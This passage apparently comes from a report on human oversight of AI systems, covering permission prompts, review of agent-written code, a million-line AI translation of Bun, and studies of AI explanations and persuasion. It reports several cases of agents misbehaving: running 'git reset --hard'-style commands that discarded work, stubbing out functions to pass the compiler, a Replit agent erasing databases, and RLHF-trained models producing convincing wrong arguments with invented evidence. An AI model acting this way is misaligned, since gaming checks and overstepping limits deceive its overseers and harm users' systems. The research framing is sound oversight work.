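The company argues, in part, that the agent shares the work of supervision by stopping to ask questions. In the company's data, Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite in the open-source logs, where the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2%. The developers who share their logs are early adopters and may work differently from Anthropic's other customers, so neither result obviously applies to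 a typical user, and an employer should not count on the agent to ask.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents on the market, found five that users could not easily stop or redirect after sending a request. Human review of these agents has to happen before they start or after they finish.

### Speed and volume are separate problems

Speed and volume are often cited together as reasons why people cannot supervise agents. Permission prompts remove the speed problem because the agent waits for an answer, but they create a volume problem because someone has to answer every prompt. With the prompts turned off, the developer has no queue to work through but can stop a bad action only by noticing it in time.

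Interrupting an agent is often feasible, because half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds and developers can undo many mistakes. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people would watch a screen attentively for 45 minutes to catch one command, and a command that deletes a database may finish in a second. Interruption comes too late for irreversible actions, which Anthropic estimates make up just 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API.

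The harm from speed could be measured directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests timing how long a person takes to acknowledge an alarm and then to gain competent control, and recording what the agent does in the meantime. The delay is a bigger problem if the agent can make 500 payments in that time than if it can send one email.

Polish caseworkers and bail judges also reviewed many cases, with only minutes for each. Their cases came from people who had lost their jobs or been arrested, and the size of the staff determined how long each case could take. Permission prompts come from a developer's own tool, and the developer can add more at any time by starting another agent. Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

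An agent can also multiply the work on its own. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in the open-source logs, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent, another agent that does part of the job. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of such systems.

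A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each agent works for *w* seconds, asks a question and then waits for the answer. If *n* agents take turns perfectly, the developer can keep them all busy only by answering each question within

*t* = *w* ÷ (*n* − 1) seconds.

If each agent works for a minute between questions, a developer with four agents has 20 seconds per answer, and one with eight has less than nine. At that pace, the developer spends all their time answering. Real questions arrive irregularly, which makes it harder to keep up.

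Waiting can harm people at a job centre, but it only leaves an agent idle. The developer can see this delay, while the consequences of approving without checking are usually hidden, and a dangerous command may go unnoticed for weeks. Running more agents therefore puts more pressure on the developer to approve quickly, even if no employer imposes a deadline.

Developers also have a remedy that caseworkers lacked, since they can choose which actions require approval. If the 0.8% estimate held for their own work and the program asked only about irreversible actions, 1,000 actions would produce eight prompts. Something would still have to identify those eight correctly, which is roughly what auto mode does now. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such prompts would be rare and important enough to deserve attention, but a person who almost never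 sees one may be out of practice at reviewing them. A company could test its staff by planting wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. If staff approve the planted proposals, the company should treat the agent as more autonomous than its settings indicate.

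## Agent-written code: work too long to read in full

A developer who answers every permission prompt still has to decide whether to accept the finished work. In most software teams, the work arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before they are added to the shared project. The colleague has far more to read than a bail judge but, unlike the judge, can run the code and see what happens.

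### Many possible faults, and no list of them

A bail score is one prediction about one person. The court later learns whether a released defendant missed a hearing, so a researcher with enough cases can compare the scores with the outcomes. A reviewer knows in advance that the score can be wrong in only two ways, too high or too low.

Suppose an agent repairs the crashing checkout page with 60 new lines of code. The page may still crash for customers who pay with a gift card. It may charge them twice if they press the button twice, or write card numbers to a file that all the staff can read. The repair may also work but leave code that the next developer can't follow. Nobody could list all the possible faults beforehand, so the reviewer has to think of each fault before looking for it.

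*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) draws a similar contrast between checking a thermometer and checking the output of a general-purpose AI model. Someone checking a thermometer knows that the reading is a temperature and can compare it with a standard, but someone checking the model's output must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference or an opinion, because each calls for a different test. The argument is theoretical, and it applies less to code, since the reviewer at least knows what the code is supposed to do.

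Complexity also makes it harder to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults a real change contains. A reviewer who finds three may have found all of them or only a tenth. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which predates AI agents, gives an expected rate of at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code, or three in a 60-line change. If that is even roughly right for agents' code, most changes contain some fault, usually a minor one, and approval means only that the reviewer considers the change good enough.

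### How 17 developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of programming agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did all three researchers, who found developers at other companies hesitant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements. The participants described four forms of oversight:

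- Before assigning a task, they set limits, for example a list of things the agent may never delete.
- They planned the work with the agent and split it into pieces small enough to test separately. One developer wrote the crucial lines himself when the agent's plan kept missing the point.
- They could watch the agent and stop it, but rarely did. On serious projects most tasks took the agent a minute or less.
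- They reviewed the finished code, which was the form they talked about most.

Much of this, like the Polish caseworkers' adjustments to answers, happens before there is anything to reject, so a count of rejected pull requests would miss it.

Participants found agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One participant spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Corrections added to the work. When an agent fixes one fault, it may alter other parts of the code, so the developer has to read everything again.

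They coped by taking shortcuts. Some judged the code by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. Some treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, a habit that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also mention. Many skimmed the code. When the work was unfamiliar, several simply trusted the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had read every line and "they looked legit".

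Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but some are much safer than others. Checking test results is safer than reading a plan, because tests give evidence about what the code does and a plan describes only what the agent was going to do. The researchers also see signs of automation bias in the trust that developers placed in agents when working in areas they didn't know well. The Go developer's case is a doubtful example under the opening chapter's definition, because someone who barely knows a language may be unable to recognise the contrary evidence. The better criticism is that he approved code he wasn't qualified to review.

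One participant read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But 17 interviews can't establish how common each shortcut is or how many faults it lets through. The participants came mostly from one rich company, and their tasks were short. Developers who now let agents run for hours may supervise them quite differently.

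### Twice the output at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as AI-authored.

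| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI probably accounts for only part of that increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that it raised output per developer 1.46-fold. The number of active developers also grew, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which left each reviewer with about twice as many pull requests. The share that nobody reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

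Reviewers handled the extra work mostly by approving without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but two of the likely causes of the Polish result were also present. Reviewers had less time for each pull request, and disagreeing took more effort than agreeing because they would normally have to explain what was wrong.

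Reviewers did not, however, scrutinize agents' code less than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with the AI label were about as likely to get a human review, drew 9% more comments and took 20% longer from first review to merge. The decline in review apparently affected all the company's code.

Other evidence is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, although projects merged all five agents' work faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most of people's AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. In data from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests were a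 median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific users may account for it.

### Why steady merge and revert rates prove little

Worse review at the company could lower the quality of its software. He and colleagues looked at two indicators of quality and describe both as stable. The merge rate drifted down slightly, as did the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts).

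Adequate review would produce a steady merge rate, but so could review that has worsened unnoticed. Suppose that 10 of every 100 pull requests contain a serious fault and reviewers stop six of them. A year later, 15 in 100 contain one, and hurried reviewers again stop six. The merge rate is the same, but the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, and nine faulty changes get through instead of four.

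Reverts are better evidence, because they come after the merge. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, and a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Reverts can also rise in number while falling as a share of pull requests. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 usage levels, AI raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold.

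They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored work more often. In the week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. This is evidence against a large increase in obvious faults. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of these indicators measures outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out some harm.

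The company could find out more by seeding errors in pull requests every few months and checking whether its reviewers' detection rate was falling.

### A million lines in 11 days

One project in May 2026 produced far more code in 11 days than anyone could read in that time. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript software. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used an unreleased Anthropic model to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, with about 64 copies of the model working at a time.

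The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, so the agents translated about 48,700 lines a day. The developer Conley cites a study in which reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects, while those who read more than 450 usually did worse. At 400 lines an hour, one day's translation would take 122 hours to read, or a full working day for 15 people. This estimate is low because the finished change added 1,009,272 lines, nearly twice the size of the original, and because the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's cites a study at Cisco which found that the best speed was 300 lines an hour or less and that reviewers' effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour.

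These reading speeds come from people reviewing ordinary human-written code, and they may differ for a translation. A reviewer who knows the original will find the structure familiar, but a thorough reviewer has to read both versions.

The company that He and colleagues studied was in a less extreme position. Its average developer changed about 12,500 lines a month in April 2026, up from 5,200 in early 2025. At 400 lines an hour, carefully reading one developer's output would take a colleague 31 hours a month, up from 13. Those 31 hours are about a fifth of the colleague's working time, which is expensive but possible. So "too long to read" can mean either that nobody could read the work or that an employer doesn't want to pay someone to read it.

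Sumner relied on other checks. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million comparisons between what the program does and what it should do. They were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without changes. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects code with many kinds of memory error. After the first pass, it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Other copies of the model checked every change for faults. Sumner read the translation guide and a lot of the code, watched for recurring problems and changed the agents' instructions when he found one. He merged the result once every test had passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

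A person supervised the process and read samples of the code. Sumner reports that it went well. He says the new version fixes 128 bugs and that Claude Code has run on it since June with hardly anyone noticing. He is describing his employer's model, so outside confirmation is useful. In July, Willison found the names of Rust files inside the installed copy of Claude Code, which confirms that the new version is in use but doesn't show how good it is.

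Bun was also an unusually favourable case. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The old program defined what the new one should do, whereas a team that asks an agent for a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with.

### Running the code and undoing it

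Bail judges learn late, or never, whether a decision was right. A developer can check whether a checkout page works by placing a test order, then trying a gift card and then an expired credit card. Each test gives an answer in seconds. The developer can also ask for a second version of the code and compare the two, whereas a court can't both release and detain the same defendant.

Mistakes in code are also easier to undo. Software teams keep a record of every change, so they can often restore an earlier version within minutes. They can limit the damage further by releasing new code to a few users first. After the merge, Sumner offered the new Bun as an opt-in trial version and postponed the official release.

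A code reviewer who lets a fault through may be able to correct it within an hour. This advantage over bail decisions weakens any direct inference from bail to code. But nobody can correct a fault until somebody notices it, and an unnoticed fault can do harm for months.

Restoring the code also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaking a password or charging customers twice. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases. The record of changes isn't entirely safe from agents either. Two minutes into the full Bun translation, several agents sharing a workspace began running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work. Sumner had to forbid such commands, which included a form of "git reset --hard", the destructive command from the opening chapter.

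### What tests miss

All of Bun's tests passed before the merge, but the new version still had 19 known faults that the old one did not. Sumner says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents wrote a placeholder value of 64 where the original allowed up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names the program could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

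In another, a line of code both checked a value and performed a necessary update. In Zig, that line always ran. The equivalent line in Rust runs in the version developers use for debugging but is left out of the version users get, so the users' version skipped the update. The two lines looked almost identical, so a reviewer who compared the Zig and Rust code side by side could easily have missed the difference too.

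Nineteen faults in a million lines is a small number, but it includes only those found by July. Bun's tests are also much better than most. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite two 2025 papers (Wang, Pradel and Liu; Zhu and colleagues) when discussing agents' repairs that passed their tests but were still broken.

Tests miss such faults because each one checks only particular cases. Say a shop wants to give a 10% discount on orders of €100 or more, and the agent writes code that gives it only above €100. Tests with orders of €50 and €150 both pass, but every customer who spends exactly €100 pays too much. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have built the same misreading into them. One interview participant argued that developers could stop reading the code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests covered everything the customer wanted, but those conditions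 are very hard to meet.

An agent can also satisfy an automatic check without doing the work. When Sumner asked for code that the compiler would accept, the model removed some errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins. He noticed and told the reviewing copies of the model to reject workarounds that needed long explanations.

Tests also change the reviewer's task. Suppose that 20 of 100 changes are faulty and the tests stop 15 of them. Of the 85 that remain, five are faulty, or about 6% instead of 20%. A developer who treats passing tests as proof that a change is correct will merge all five. One who keeps reviewing has to find the faults that nobody thought to test for, which are rarer than before and the hardest to catch.

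### Advice that nobody can run

Unlike code, a legal memo can't be tested by running it. Suppose a city asks an AI model whether it may ban short-term holiday lets and how a ban would affect rents. A lawyer can look up every case the memo cites, and an economist can redo its calculations. But it takes judgment to decide whether the memo overlooked a better argument, and its arguments may not be properly tested until a court case years later. Rents will also change for other reasons, so the city may never learn whether the forecast was right.

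Naito names patent examination, court filings and academic peer review as fields where no mechanical check can establish that a document is correct. Reviewers there can keep up only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of documents that arrive in a given period, *L* the time needed to review one properly, and *C* the reviewers' total time. For code, tests can reduce *L*. In the other fields, the obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers, but this doesn't help for long if the load keeps growing at a constant rate *g*. Multiplying the staff by *k* then delays the overload by ln *k* ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, so at 30% growth a year, doubling the staff buys about 2.6 years. Naito stresses that the model is uncalibrated, and growth may well slow down by itself.

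There is better evidence on what happens when reviewers have too little time. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. No AI was involved, so the finding should also apply wherever AI-written applications leave examiners less time for each one.

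Some parts of such documents are easy to check, such as whether a cited paper exists. Yet Naito also cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted by peer reviewers at two computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. A developer's tests run automatically on every change, but a reference gets checked only if a busy reviewer decides to look it up.

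## Written reasons: when the system argues for its answer

Kentucky's judges heard a risk level over the phone, and Polish caseworkers saw one of three profiles on a screen. Neither result came with an argument. A language model that suggests a diagnosis or a legal position can add a page of reasons why it is right.

People make two opposite predictions about how a rationale affects a reviewer. Some expect it to give the reviewer something to check. When a model suggests pneumonia because the X-ray shows a shadow on the left lung, the doctor can look there and reject the diagnosis if there is no shadow. Others expect a rationale to make any answer more convincing, so that the doctor reads a fluent paragraph full of correct terminology and stops looking.

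Researchers can tell these effects apart with the measures from the opening chapter. Reasons that help reviewers check answers should raise *d′*, while reasons that only make reviewers more likely to agree should lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. To test this, researchers need to compare reviewers who see reasons with reviewers who don't, using both right and wrong answers.

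### Explanations before chatbots

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with early experiments that seemed to show that people decide better when a program explains itself. In these experiments, the program was usually much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to recognise fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the program's help, but the program alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the program more often would have raised their score, even if they never understood the explanation.

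Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the program were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Some saw only the program's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted the influential words in reviews and gave written justifications for LSAT answers. They often made people more accurate when the program was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. This suggests that explanations mostly made people more likely to agree with the program.

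Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results reflect a choice rather than a fixed weakness. People check when the effort seems worthwhile. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task without help. For example, to verify a written explanation of an answer about a long passage, a person still has to read the passage.

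In one study, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, and when a correct answer paid more.

A simplified version of this reasoning is that checking pays when

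*c* < *p* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the answer is wrong, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer. If one answer in 20 is wrong and each accepted error takes an hour to repair, checking is worth up to three minutes per answer. If the model improves until only one in 200 is wrong, checking is worth just 18 seconds. A good rationale lowers *c*, but a better model also lowers *p*, which gives reviewers less reason to read the rationale at all. The formula assumes that a check always finds the error and that the reviewer knows how often the model is wrong, and neither is usually true.

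### The same answer with and without a rationale

Researchers have since made this comparison with language models, and their results conflict. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave participants right and wrong answers, with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely somewhat more on right answers, though the effect was smaller than that of explanations, and less on wrong ones. A source gives the reader evidence that doesn't come from the model, as the county's records did for Allegheny's screeners.

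People paid some attention to the explanations. They relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies than when the explanation was consistent or missing. An inconsistent rationale can therefore help people notice a mistake, but they don't scrutinize a wrong answer in the same way when the argument for it is consistent.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), reasons helped with right and wrong answers. The participants answered LSAT questions with help from a model that was right 60% of the time on its own:

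| What participants saw besides the question | Their accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The model's answer only | 48.5% |
| Predicted probabilities | 47.0% |
| An explanation by an expert | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

People who saw only the model's answer would have done better by copying it every time. Those who also saw the language model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates of any group. That implies a *d′* of at least 1.2, higher than for Allegheny's screeners. But they still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected, or 21% of all answers.

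Reasons may have helped here because they were easy to check. LSAT questions are hard, but they contain everything needed to judge an answer, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the question's text. This can't fully account for the result, though, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions. The newer explanations may have been better, or the participants more careful.

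*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. People who agreed more also noticed fewer of the flaws. This correlation doesn't establish that agreement made people miss flaws, because someone who misses a flaw also has less reason to disagree.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often answers that people judged correct were wrong. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer. They judged 64.5% of the answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong. These percentages depend partly on how often the model erred, so they don't measure how well people detected errors. But people judged more answers correct when they saw traces, or explanations generated afterwards, than when they saw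 neither.

Of the answers people accepted, the smallest share were wrong when the display gave arguments both for and against the answer. Bansal and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a pilot with beer reviews, where highlighting the evidence for both readings led to less overreliance than highlighting the evidence for one. A developer or employer could easily adopt this format, but showing arguments against every answer will also make people doubt the right ones.

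### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The best-known recent evidence for written reasons comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4, first released in 2023, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

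Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped the radiologists recognise the model's mistakes.

Their more detailed figures give only weak support for this. The groups did not receive the same advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. What matters for human review is how radiologists responded to right and wrong advice. The ranges below cover cases with sound and unsound explanations:

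| | Plain diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The main difference was that they followed correct diagnoses more readily, which is valuable but doesn't mean they caught more errors. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasons. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct did find one.

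The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on the quality of the argument. When a correct diagnosis came with step-by-step reasons, they followed it in 91% of cases if the explanation was right and 94% if the explanation was wrong. They may have judged the diagnosis against the scan and paid little attention to the text.

The ranked list did worst when GPT-4's first choice was wrong. The researchers suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. If so, listing alternatives doesn't have the same effect as arguing against the answer. But GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one unusual case could change the figures considerably.

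### Trained physicians and planted errors

A smaller trial tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. Its principal investigator was Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, according to the trial registration on MedPath. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 44 physicians came from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

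Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ordinary reference sources available. They could also choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. A random half received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

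Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

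These differences are averages over all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, scores on the cases with errors must have dropped by about 28 points. That is a large effect, given that the physicians were free to ignore the advice and had trained to question it.

However, the trial had no group without AI advice, so the difference could have two causes. Wrong advice may have misled physicians who would otherwise have got the case right, which would be automation bias. Or they may have done as well as they would have alone, while the other group benefited from correct advice. Suppose physicians get 70% of cases right alone and 90% with good advice. If they recognise and ignore every piece of bad advice, they will still score 20 points lower on those cases than the group with good advice. The trial therefore shows that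 physicians do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but not whether, or by how much, they do worse than with no advice.

It also does not isolate the effect of reasons, because both groups received the same kind of recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, says that the studies it identified did not directly test whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely. The mammogram experiment that the European Data Protection Supervisor cited shows that wrong advice can greatly reduce accuracy even without fluent language. The program suggested only a category, and when it was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

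A follow-up trial suggests that physicians can do better with the same kind of flawed advice if they also see signs of how reliable it is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again used six cases, with errors in the advice for three, but with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured rating based on the judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The rating showed them where to look for errors, which the rationale of a confident but mistaken model can't be expected to do.

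### Biased recommendations in hiring

Advice can also sway people when no single decision is clearly a mistake. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. They controlled the quality of the résumés and indicated race through names and affinity group memberships. Without AI, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of each race equally often. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Under some conditions, even people who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant followed the bias.

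The 90% is the highest figure across the conditions, not the average. The experiment varied the bias in the recommendations but not whether they came with reasons, so it can't show what reasons would add. It does show that a recommendation can influence people who don't respect it, much as Polish caseworkers let stand the results of a program that many considered useless.

A participant who saw only one pair of similar résumés had little reason to object to either choice. The bias, like the preset shares behind the Polish profiles, is visible only across many decisions. An employer who wants to find it should count the recommendations for each group instead of asking managers to examine each one more closely.

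### Training on human approval

Developers train language models differently from risk scores. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, training can make such answers more common.

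Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained small models for two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it. The students could run the program and write their own tests.

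The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. They also caught fewer of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Detection rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, ratings of general chatbot answers | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, a stand-in for human judgment | 70% | 52% |

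The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. Those judging arguments used their full three minutes in both cases, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed how the output was wrong. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Afterwards, wrong arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence that evaluators found more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, inconsistencies made people more cautious. That safeguard is less useful if training on approval can remove the inconsistencies while leaving the answer wrong.

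The programs became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem had passed 58% but often failed the evaluator's first test. Being able to run the code gives a developer a big advantage over a bail judge, but it offered less protection when training had favoured programs that pass simple tests.

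A risk score fitted to recorded outcomes has no such pressure. The developers might choose the weights that minimise

Σ (*y* − *q*)²,

where *q* is the predicted chance that a defendant will miss a hearing and *y* is 1 if the defendant missed it and 0 if not. Whether a judge found the score convincing appears nowhere in this sum. A wrong prediction counts against the formula even if every judge believed it.

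RLHF trains a model to maximise the average rating its answers are predicted to get. Suppose a model can give either of two wrong answers to a question. One contradicts itself, so raters would approve it 10% of the time, and the other reads well, so they would approve it 60% of the time. Training on approval favours the second answer, while training on correctness would reward neither. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

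Risk scores have other problems, such as the missing outcomes in bail and the preset shares in Poland, but these don't select for errors that a reviewer will accept. Studies of bail and welfare therefore can't show how well people review a system whose training has favored errors that are hard to notice.

The size of this effect in current systems is uncertain. The models had only about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), very small by today's standards. For programming, they were rewarded for how their programs performed on the two simplest tests, which imitates how the students judged code but doesn't use their ratings. The time limits also mattered, because few people can read several thousand words and evaluate an argument about them in three minutes. Developers can avoid part of the problem where they can check answers automatically. Automatic checking is harder for a legal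 memo, because there is no list of correct answers to train on.

### Persuasion about open questions

Current models are persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the policies and had done about eight hours of paid preparation.

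The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a chat unrelated to politics, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on how the AI argued narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims closely tracked how far people changed their minds, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought the other side had lied or made things up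 (a correlation of 0.05).

The participants in this experiment discussed whether a country should adopt a policy. That is partly a question of values, so someone who changed their mind had not necessarily made an error. Participants also weren't responsible for finding mistakes and lost nothing by being persuaded. A reviewer can place a test order to check an agent's claim that it has fixed the checkout page, however well the agent argues. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often human reviewers catch errors, though it is relevant to advice that nobody can test, such as a forecast of how a ban on holiday lets would affect rents.

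People's difficulty in recognising false claims is more likely to carry over. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to look any of them up. A reviewer with a written memo can take longer, but if each claim takes two minutes to verify, 37 claims take about an hour and a quarter. Each added claim can make an answer more convincing, but the answer also takes longer to check. Employers could ask for rationales that contain only the few claims on which the answer depends, each with a source. A short argument could still mislead a reviewer, since the AI limited to human length persuaded people as well as the coached debaters did.

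Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion fades. Among people they contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is an important limit for a political campaign, but it does little to help a reviewer, because an approval takes effect at once.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

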